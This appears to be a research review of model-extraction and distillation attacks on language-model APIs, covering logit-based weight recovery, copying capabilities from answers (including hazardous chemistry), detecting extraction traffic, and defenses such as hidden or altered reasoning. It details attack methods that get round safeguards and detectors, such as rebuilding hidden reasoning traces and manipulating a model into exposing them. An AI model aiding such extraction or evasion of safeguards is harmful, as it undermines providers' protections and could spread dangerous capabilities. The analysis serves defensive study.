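The team extracted the output matrix only from ada and babbage, for $16 in total, and later deleted the data. With the best choice of G, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In tests on open-weight models, a random matrix was off by about 0.02. An attacker couldn't choose G this way, because doing so requires the true matrix.

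Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated from their data that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a hidden size of at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true number was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers would only raise the estimate. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many for each token. The guess remains unconfirmed, and some models, such as babbage-002, have hidden sizes that are not powers of two.

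### What APIs expose now

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Hiding the log probabilities isn't enough if customers can still set a bias. The team could recover logits, at about 3.7 queries each, by changing the biases and watching which token the model chose. Removing the bias setting stops all these versions of the attack, but takes away a useful tool. A provider can also stop customers from combining the bias with log probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive, or add noise to the logits.

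Most commercial APIs now reveal at most the log probability of each token the model writes and don't let customers set a bias, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

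Ellis and colleagues tested what an attacker can still learn from one log probability per token. Their method samples from many prompts until enough of them have produced the same tokens to build a smaller version of Q. On 32 open-weight models, its estimates of the hidden size were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. It also uses response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, with average errors of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion weights. It doesn't recover the weights themselves. A typical attack takes about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens.

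An attacker may be able to estimate a model's size from ordinary text answers, without log probabilities, so hiding logits can't prevent it. Ellis and colleagues describe Li's (2026) method of asking a model obscure factual questions and comparing its accuracy with that of open-weight models of known size, since larger models can store more facts.

Providers have other reasons to restrict logits besides protecting weights. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used next-token probabilities to recover hidden prompts, such as a company's private instructions to a model. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) found that a model's logits for different prompts are so closely related that a response to one prompt can be generated by combining the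 model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. In principle, this could weaken a safeguard that checks only whether each prompt is harmful, but it requires far more detailed outputs than current APIs provide.

### What the last layer is worth

The output matrix is a small part of a large model. In Llama 3 70B, it has 128,256 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 1.05 billion weights, which is 1.5% of the model. An attacker who could see the logits would learn even this part only up to an unknown matrix G, which has 67 million entries.

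Without the earlier layers, the attacker has no hidden vectors to multiply by the matrix, so the gap recovered is zero for every capability. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They left open whether such attacks could ever pose a greater threat than training a copy on the model's answers.

An attacker could in theory learn more about G. Most language models normalize the hidden vector before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Finding the exact shape of this ellipse would determine about half of the unknown numbers in G. In the 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with 1 million weights and a hidden size of 64, but the expense and running time rise steeply with the hidden size. For a model as wide as Llama 3 70B, they estimate the queries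 alone would cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years with their program on 64 processors, though that is a rough extrapolation from much smaller cases.

The attack is more useful for identifying models. Two models almost never produce logits in the same h-dimensional space, so one complete set of logits can show which model it came from. An outsider can also detect changes that a provider hasn't announced. In the 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues suggest these interpretations:

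| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor their space | No update |
| The logits, but not their space | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of some layers |
| The space, by a low-rank amount | A LoRA adapter |
| The whole space | Fine-tuning of all the weights |

This test could help a developer who suspects that another company is serving a stolen copy of its model. Unlike a watermark in the weights, it needs only logits from the suspected copy. But a thief can hide the logits or fine-tune the model slightly, so a failure to match wouldn't prove that the model is different.

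### Why deeper layers are harder

The attack stops at the last layer because the steps before it are not linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further, and listed several reasons why the methods for ReLU networks don't work on language models. Those methods change an input by a tiny amount and measure the effect on the output, but a language model's input consists of tokens, which an API customer can't change by tiny amounts. APIs also return numbers with limited precision, so rounding may hide small effects.

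Language models also have attention layers, normalization and connections that skip layers, which the older attacks can't handle. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyzes how an attacker could recover attention weights, but in a simplified setting with no immediate implications for real models. Size is another obstacle, since Llama 3 70B has about 58,000 times as many weights as the ReLU network with 1.2 million.

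Quantization might make G easier to find, because it limits each entry of W to a few values. Carlini and colleagues point out that only one choice of G would then produce a valid matrix. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but particular cases could be easier. An attacker who found G would have the exact output matrix but none of the layers before it.

### When the base model is public

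An attacker who knows the earlier layers can compute the hidden vectors, so G is no longer a problem. In the example above, someone who knew that the first two hidden vectors were (1, 2) and (3, 1) could solve for the row for "red" from two equations, a + 2b = 1 and 3a + b = 3. The solution, (1, 0), is the true row.

In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021), Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues tested this on text classifiers built from BERT, a public model that turns each text into 768 numbers. The owner adds a private last layer that turns these numbers into a score for each category. The SST-2 task has two categories, positive and negative sentiment, and the MNLI task has three. The API returned log probabilities for every category.

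| Task | What the owner trained | Accuracy of the original | Queries | Copy agrees with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Last layer only | 75% | 769 | 100% |
| SST-2 | Whole model | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| MNLI | Last layer only | 43% | 1,536 | 100% |
| MNLI | Whole model | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

When the owner had trained only the last layer, the attack copied the classifier perfectly. When the owner had fine-tuned the whole model, its hidden vectors no longer matched those from the public version of BERT, and the copies were much worse. The perfectly copied classifiers were also the least accurate. On MNLI, the original got only 43% right, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the copy was of little use.

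A modern open-weight model's hidden vectors might be good enough for an accurate classifier without fine-tuning. A company could use such a classifier to detect fraud or block dangerous requests. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a copy of a detector can help people avoid detection, although copying it wouldn't give anyone a dangerous capability. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that ordinary sentences from the task worked well as queries, so the owner can't rely on noticing strange queries to detect an attack. Returning only the classifier's decision would withhold the probabilities that this attack uses.

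If the owner has fine-tuned the whole model, training a copy on its answers works better than solving equations. Copies trained with 6,734 queries for SST-2 agreed with the originals on 93% of inputs, and copies trained with 39,270 queries for MNLI agreed on 75%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried computing a new last layer for the trained copies. Across six kinds of model and three tasks, this usually raised accuracy, but by at most about 3 points.

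## How much capability can be copied by training on a model's answers?

Solving equations recovers at most part of a large model's last layer, but a copier can reproduce the model's abilities without its weights by distilling it. The copier collects answers from the model, called the teacher, and trains another model, called the student, on them. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the same method works on a competitor's model.

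### Learning from text or from probabilities

A student can learn from the tokens the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token. Let T(v) be the teacher's probability for token v at some position in an answer, and S(v) the student's. Training on text reduces

text loss = average over positions of −log S(token the teacher wrote).

Training on probabilities reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two models agree exactly:

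probability loss = average over positions of Σ T(v) log(T(v)/S(v)).

Here is one position with three possible tokens. The last two rows show how strongly each kind of training pushes the student's logits up or down.

| | "rises" | "falls" | "stalls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Push from the probabilities | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
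| Push from text, if the teacher wrote "rises" | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Training on the text pushes "falls" down, although the student's probability for it was already right. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, the pushes from its answers would average to those in the third row. Text therefore carries the same information with more noise, so someone copying the model needs more of it.

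*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that training a student to match the teacher's probabilities requires the teacher's full distribution and a student that splits text into the same tokens. Commercial APIs rarely provide the distribution, so copying a commercial model usually means training on the text it produces. That text also mixes the teacher's decisions with its style, so some of a small student's training goes toward imitating the style.

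Another weakness, called exposure bias, is that the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own, including its mistakes. One remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher score every token, which requires access to the teacher throughout training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) compared the two approaches on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with 8-billion-weight teachers and 1-billion-weight students. The best students trained on teacher-written text averaged 73%, and the best trained on their own text averaged 72%. Those trained on their own text did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage didn't reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

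The choice of loss mattered more. The probability loss above gave 71% to 73% in every setting. The reverse version, which swaps S and T and mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, gave anywhere from 35% to 72%. These students had access to the teacher's full probabilities, but if the result also holds for text, a saved collection of answers is almost as useful as continued access, and closing a copier's account would do little to stop them from using the answers they already have.

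### The early dispute over style

In early 2023, several groups trained open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of up to 13 billion weights. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the training led to little or no improvement on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving.

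The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the best-trained copy also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the untrained model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The copies also sounded as confident as ChatGPT, so workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss their errors.

Imitation worked much better when the training questions were like those on the test. The researchers trained some copies on a broad mix of nearly 90,000 conversations and answers, and others on 6,000 short factual questions like those in the Natural Questions test.

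| Model | Before training | Broad mix | Matching questions | ChatGPT | Gap recovered with matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | 0.64 |

The broad mix made both models worse at this test. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding imitation data, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should focus on building better base models. They also noted that they had used simple methods and hadn't tried reinforcement learning. For misuse, their second result matters more than their first, because someone who wants one dangerous capability doesn't need a broad copy.

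### What makes a copy succeed

Later experiments also suggest that the student model's starting ability is important. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics solutions written by three commercial models.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
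| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The starting score of 0.8 on school problems probably reflects failure to answer in the required format, as with the untrained Llama model in the steering experiments, so the large jump may overstate the gain in ability. On the harder MATH problems, training on the solutions added at most 5 points over training on plain answers.

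A stronger student can gain far more. For R1-Distill-32B, described earlier, training on another model's worked solutions raised the MATH-500 score by 36.5 points.

The teacher can also be too strong for the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training text and the teacher's own loss. A very large student with unlimited text would approach the teacher, but for a student of fixed size, improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, reports the same problem in practice in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026). He writes that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

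The prompts have to cover the abilities the copier wants. Lambert estimates that a typical set for this kind of training has around a million prompts, and thinks good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. Training a narrow skill takes far fewer prompts.

It also matters whether the answers include the model's reasoning. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, trained pruned copies of Qwen3-32B to sort financial headlines into 35 categories. Copies that learned the teacher model's reasoning as well as the category needed fewer examples than those that learned only the category, and they regained some of the general knowledge that pruning had removed. But the reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens and the category to only a few, so the category counted for too little in ordinary training, which became unstable. The researchers fixed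 this by giving each part half of the total loss, whatever its length.

### The evidence from hazardous chemistry

These studies measured harmless skills. Kaunismaa and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on a dangerous one. They trained open-weight models on a safeguarded model's answers to questions that looked harmless, then graded the trained models on eight hazardous-chemistry tasks. The open-weight models' refusals had already been removed, so the experiment measured knowledge and skill rather than willingness to answer.

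After training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B closed 39% of the gap between its original score and that of Claude without safeguards, and Llama 3.1 8B closed 25%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers gave little improvement or made the model worse. Someone with an open-weight model and public textbooks therefore could not have got the same result by training on the books.

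The effect grew with each newer teacher from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also grew with the amount of data, but some tasks kept improving up to 10,000 examples while others stopped improving at about 500.

Style can't explain the gain, because training on answers about more distant sciences recovered much less of the capability, even though those answers had a similar length and format. The researchers also kept the answers to similar lengths because their grader tends to rate longer answers as more detailed.

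Safeguards reduced the effect but did not prevent it. In a separate comparison, training on openly harmful answers recovered 51% of the gap, while training on harmless ones recovered 34%, so blocking the harmful answers removed about a third of the gain.

The paper's largest figure is 71%, the share of the gap that Llama 3.3 70B recovered with Claude 4 Opus as the teacher. But the researchers measured the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude 4 Opus scores higher than Sonnet on these tasks, Llama recovered a smaller share of the gap to its teacher. The 71% is also an average of eight ratios. On one task, Llama beat Sonnet and so recovered about 180% of the gap, and without that task the average would be about 56%.

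All these scores come from a language model that compared written instructions. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs they judged, but those pairs covered only four of the tasks. It also missed about half of the planted mistakes. Grading by counting expected keywords instead would have raised the 39% to 62%. None of the tests shows whether a person could carry out the instructions. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since Llama 3.3, and nobody knows how much a current one would gain from training on a current teacher's answers.

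### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude on a large scale, through over 16 million exchanges made from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it made a further accusation against Alibaba, which the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, describes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026).

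| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint that February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

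In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, not a supplement to it.

At talks in July, Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering,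 algorithms, data and model design.

Training a model on another model's answers is legal and common. OpenAI and Anthropic object when it breaks their terms of use, which restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The 2023 copies of ChatGPT picked up some of its caution and became less toxic, but a copy's owner can train that caution away. Military use is another concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed over 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems.

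### How much did the companies gain?

Anthropic counted the exchanges itself and described the skills the companies were after, but it didn't measure how much their models improved. To find that out, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two. No public account includes such a test.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026), Lambert roughly estimates how much data the exchanges could have yielded, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which could noticeably improve a model's later training. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 to 4 billion, and Lambert expects that to have had a negligible effect.

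That judgment concerns a general-purpose model. A campaign too small to matter commercially could still transfer a narrow capability. Kaunismaa and colleagues recovered 39% of the gap in one dangerous field with about 5,000 answers, a thirtieth of the number of exchanges reported for DeepSeek.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both, so GPT-5 could only have contributed to later updates. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on that model.

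The narrowing gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much capability can be copied this way either. SCSP's estimates, read from a chart of a general ability index, put the Chinese frontier about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, although the alleged campaigns were under way by then. It might have grown more without them. SCSP cautions that the narrowing doesn't show what caused it.

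Distillation may matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Answers from a stronger model can give it a good start, especially in a field that is new to the developer. Beren (2026) also thinks distillation is useful for starting reasoning training, but doubts that losing it would slow Chinese developers much (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*). The "main reason" claim therefore looks too strong on the public evidence, though the agencies may have unpublished evidence.

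### Detecting extraction traffic

A single question from a copier usually looks like any other question. Detection has to rely on patterns across many of them. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turned each question into a text embedding and compared batches of 1,500 questions with past traffic from ordinary users. Their measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

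average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If questions in each batch have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another but only 0.3 to those in the other batch, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.3) = 0.4. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than for 95% of comparisons between ordinary batches, so the provider can set this threshold without examples of attacks.

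The table shows how often this detector and two others flagged a batch, averaged over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The Mahalanobis method measures how far questions are from the average for normal traffic, and PRADA is an older detector built for image models.

| Copier's share of the batch | New detector | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
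| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a service that receives a billion questions a day would fill about 667,000 batches and get 2,000 false alarms. If one batch in a thousand came entirely from copiers, the detector would catch all 667 of those batches, but three out of four alarms would be false.

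The detector works much better on large batches. In tests on five of the combinations, with copiers sending 10% of the questions, it flagged 94% of batches of 1,500 but only 5% of batches of 100. Limits on individual accounts therefore work poorly against a large network of accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could send that many, and the average account would not have filled one batch of 1,500.

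Pooling all customers' traffic dilutes the copier's share. The same campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If the provider handled 100 million a day, the copier's share would be 0.6%, far below the 5% at which the detector already misses four batches in ten. Anthropic reports that one proxy network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

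Providers therefore need to identify which accounts are linked before they test the traffic. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, synchronized timing and technical data about the requests. The US agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see, because the companies the agencies named spread their requests over several providers.

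Liu and colleagues' results may not carry over fully to such campaigns. The study used questions drawn from medical topics, reading exercises and Wikipedia text. It did not test long sessions with a coding agent, which may look much more like a paying customer's work. The detector also depends on clean records of normal traffic. When copiers' questions made up 5% of those records, false alarms rose to 63%. In one test, choosing questions that looked more normal lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but also cut the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

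Some defenses score each session for signs of copying and respond while the copying is under way. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) steered suspected copiers toward facts of little use, which lowered the copies' agreement with the original model by 6.2% on average. Their score rises with activity in a session, so the defense responds later when a copier splits the work across several sessions.

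Copying is hardest to detect when it takes few answers and targets a narrow capability. The 5,000 answers in the chemistry experiment would fill fewer than four of Liu and colleagues' batches, and one customer could collect them without a network of accounts. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers check who customers are before giving them access to advanced scientific help.

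## Do hidden reasoning and altered outputs prevent copying?

Copiers are hard to detect, so developers have also tried to make a model's outputs less useful as training data. They can hide the model's reasoning, or alter what it writes so that a student model trained on it performs worse. Both measures also disadvantage honest customers, who receive the same outputs.

### Why reasoning traces are valuable

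For the question 17 × 24, a model's reasoning trace might be "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", and its answer "408". Training a student model on the trace gives it an example of a method that works for other numbers, while training it on the answer alone gives it only one result.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full trace and return at most a summary. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are typically about a quarter as long as its traces. Full traces can expose private information or a company's hidden instructions, which is another reason to hide them.

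But a good summary reveals much of the method. For the example above, it might be "split 24 into 20 and 4, then add the two products", and anyone who knows basic arithmetic could write out the missing steps. Researchers do this on a large scale with a helper model, which writes a plausible trace from the question, the answer and the summary. The new trace may differ from the original, but this doesn't matter if it works as training data.

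### How to test a defense

A fair test compares three students that differ only in their training data:

benefit left = (protected outputs − no outputs) / (unprotected outputs − no outputs).

Each term is the score of a student trained on those outputs. Suppose the student scores 30 without the teacher's outputs, 50 with unprotected ones and 35 with protected ones. The student gains 5 points from the protected outputs instead of 20, so the benefit left is 5/20, or 0.25, and the defense removed three quarters of the copier's gain. A value of 1 would mean the defense removed none of the gain.

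The result also depends on when researchers measure it. A copier can process the protected outputs before training the student on them, and can train it further afterward. Anthropic reports that copying campaigns also collect tasks for reinforcement learning, so a test run right after distillation may miss the most important stage of training.

### Rebuilding traces from summaries

Zhang and colleagues first tested reconstruction on DeepSeek-R1, which shows its full traces. Their helper had learned to write traces by training on those of a much weaker model with 1.5 billion weights. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.3 before training and 24.0 after training on R1's answers and summaries. It scored 36.3 with reconstructed traces and 43.7 with R1's real traces, so reconstruction gave about 0.52 of the gain from real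 traces. When the traces were reconstructed without the summaries, the student scored only 29.7, or 0.09 of that gain.

The researchers then copied GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning traces they couldn't see, using 10,000 questions that cost $173 in API fees. The strong helper in the table learned from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training data | Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | Llama 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen 7B, JEEBench | Llama 8B, JEEBench |
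|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Traces from the weak model itself | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Reconstructed, weak helper | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 itself | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Reconstructed, strong helper | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |

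Students trained on reconstructed traces scored far higher than those trained on answers and summaries, but mostly because training on answers and summaries lowered students' scores. Compared with no training, the weak helper's traces added between 0.2 and 6.2 points. GPT-5.4 mini scores 91.4 on MATH-500 and 85.1 on JEEBench, so these traces closed at most 13% of the gap between untrained students and GPT-5.4 mini. The strong helper's traces worked better, but training directly on DeepSeek-R1's traces worked about as well, and a copier could get those without using GPT-5.4 mini. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, no student trained on reconstructed GPT-5.4 mini traces scored higher than before training.

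Hiding the summaries too may not help for long. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a helper that needs only the question and the final response, and that also works on models it wasn't trained on. When they used it to train a student with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 DeepSeek responses, the student's MATH-500 score rose from 15.0 to 33.2, compared with 23.0 for a student trained on DeepSeek's real traces. Real traces often contain dead ends, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a helper given the answer writes a cleaner path to it.

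Shen and colleagues also report that the same student's score rose from 3.5% to 19.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. But guessing would score 25%, so the gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format and is weak evidence that scientific ability can be copied this way.

### Adding reinforcement learning

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that serious copiers would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, since the two together work better than either alone. In the paper's experiments, distillation mainly increased the number of problems a student model could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made the model solve those problems more reliably.

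The test used Llama 3.2 3B, with an open-weight Qwen model as the teacher and another version of the same Llama model as the helper. All three students in the table finished training with reinforcement learning.

| Traces used before reinforcement learning | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Reconstructed from summaries | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |

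On the two harder tests, the reconstructed traces helped the student about 3 points less than the full traces before reinforcement learning, but just as much afterward. On the easier GSM8K problems, the student did worse with reconstructed traces than with none, until a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning closed that gap.

This is better evidence that the information came from the summaries than the GPT-5.4 mini experiment is. When the helper wrote traces without seeing the summaries, training on those traces brought no gain on the harder tests after reinforcement learning. Training on the unexpanded summaries brought almost no gain either.

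Javaheri and colleagues got similar results with commercial models. They had also obtained full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini for comparison, and had told the companies how they did it. Reconstructed traces again worked about as well as full ones on the harder problems. However, full traces from these two models raised the student's average score across the three tests to about 29, compared with 30.5 for traces from the open-weight Qwen model. With a student this small, the experiment can't show whether a commercial model's reasoning is more useful for training than an open-weight model's.

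The finding also rests on one student model. Qwen2.5 students ended up with the same scores whether or not they had trained on any traces first, and two other small models were too weak to test. The students that had reinforcement learning after distillation had at most 3 billion weights, and all the tests were in mathematics.

### Altering the text

Antidistillation sampling changes which words the teacher writes. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the copier's student and estimates how much training on each possible next token would harm it. The teacher then samples from

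adjusted logit = original logit + λ × estimated harm to the student.

At λ = 0 the text is normal. A larger λ favors tokens that are still plausible but make worse training data.

Javaheri and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The scores are averages over the same three mathematics tests.

| Teacher's outputs | Accuracy the teacher loses | Student before reinforcement learning | Student after |
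|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Unaltered | 0% | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Low alteration | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Mild alteration | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| High alteration | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

Students trained on mildly altered text kept 47% of the benefit right after distillation. After reinforcement learning, they did as well as students trained on normal text, and only the high alteration setting still hurt performance.

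The paper's title overstates this result. After reinforcement learning, even the unaltered outputs had added only 0.3 points, so the defense had almost no benefit to remove. On Llama 3.2 3B, where unaltered outputs did help, the defense removed the benefit. The student scored 24.3 with reinforcement learning alone and 27.9 with unaltered outputs first, but 22.3 with outputs altered at the low setting and 21.4 at the mild setting. Javaheri and colleagues point out that the lower scores may just be the effect of learning from a worse teacher.

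The greater problem is that altering outputs can make the model less accurate for honest users. Few providers would accept a 10% drop in accuracy to make copying harder, and the drop can be much larger. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) applied antidistillation sampling to a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. The weakest setting they tested barely changed its accuracy on the MATH collection but cut its GSM8K accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%. Many altered traces were ungrammatical or kept repeating the same tokens, so a copier could easily filter them out.

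Hartman and colleagues propose deleting sentences from the finished trace instead. They target sentences that plan the next step, express doubt or check earlier work, because these strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. The teacher's answers don't change, and students trained on the shortened traces did worse. But the deletions also make the traces harder to follow. On MATH, a language model rated their coherence, fluency and completeness at 4.62 before any deletions, 4.34 after up to 5 deletions and 2.56 after up to 30. A helper that can build a trace from a summary might also be able to fill in the missing sentences.

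### Altering the probabilities

Some APIs also return next-token probabilities. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make these less useful to a student model in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. They measure the useful information as I(X; Z | Y), which is how much the logits Z reveal about the preceding text X beyond what the correct next token Y reveals. If the logits revealed only the correct token, this quantity would be zero, and a student would learn no more from them than from text.

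The defense multiplies the logits by a trained matrix:

new logits = (I + AB) × old logits.

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and AB is a low-rank correction like those in adapters. Training keeps the correct token likely while changing the direction of the updates a student would make.

Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix such as I + AB can't increase the information in them, but the proof doesn't show that this reduces the information. An invertible matrix preserves all of it, and I + AB is almost always invertible. The defense therefore probably keeps the information but makes it harder for a student model to use.

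Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.4 on MATH-500 after training on worked solutions alone, 50.8 with the teacher's original probabilities added, and 44.0 with the altered ones. A copier who noticed the harm could drop the probabilities and still get 49.4, so the defense would take away only 1.4 points. On GSM8K, the altered probabilities kept 69% of the benefit. The main experiments didn't include reinforcement learning after this training.

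The teacher's own MATH-500 accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. Customers who use probabilities to judge a model's confidence would probably also find the altered ones less reliable. Most commercial APIs already restrict probabilities, so few providers would gain much from this method.

### OpenAI's case

Some copiers apparently want the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an effort, under way by early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated interactions with the models so that the hidden reasoning could be exposed, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with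 Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

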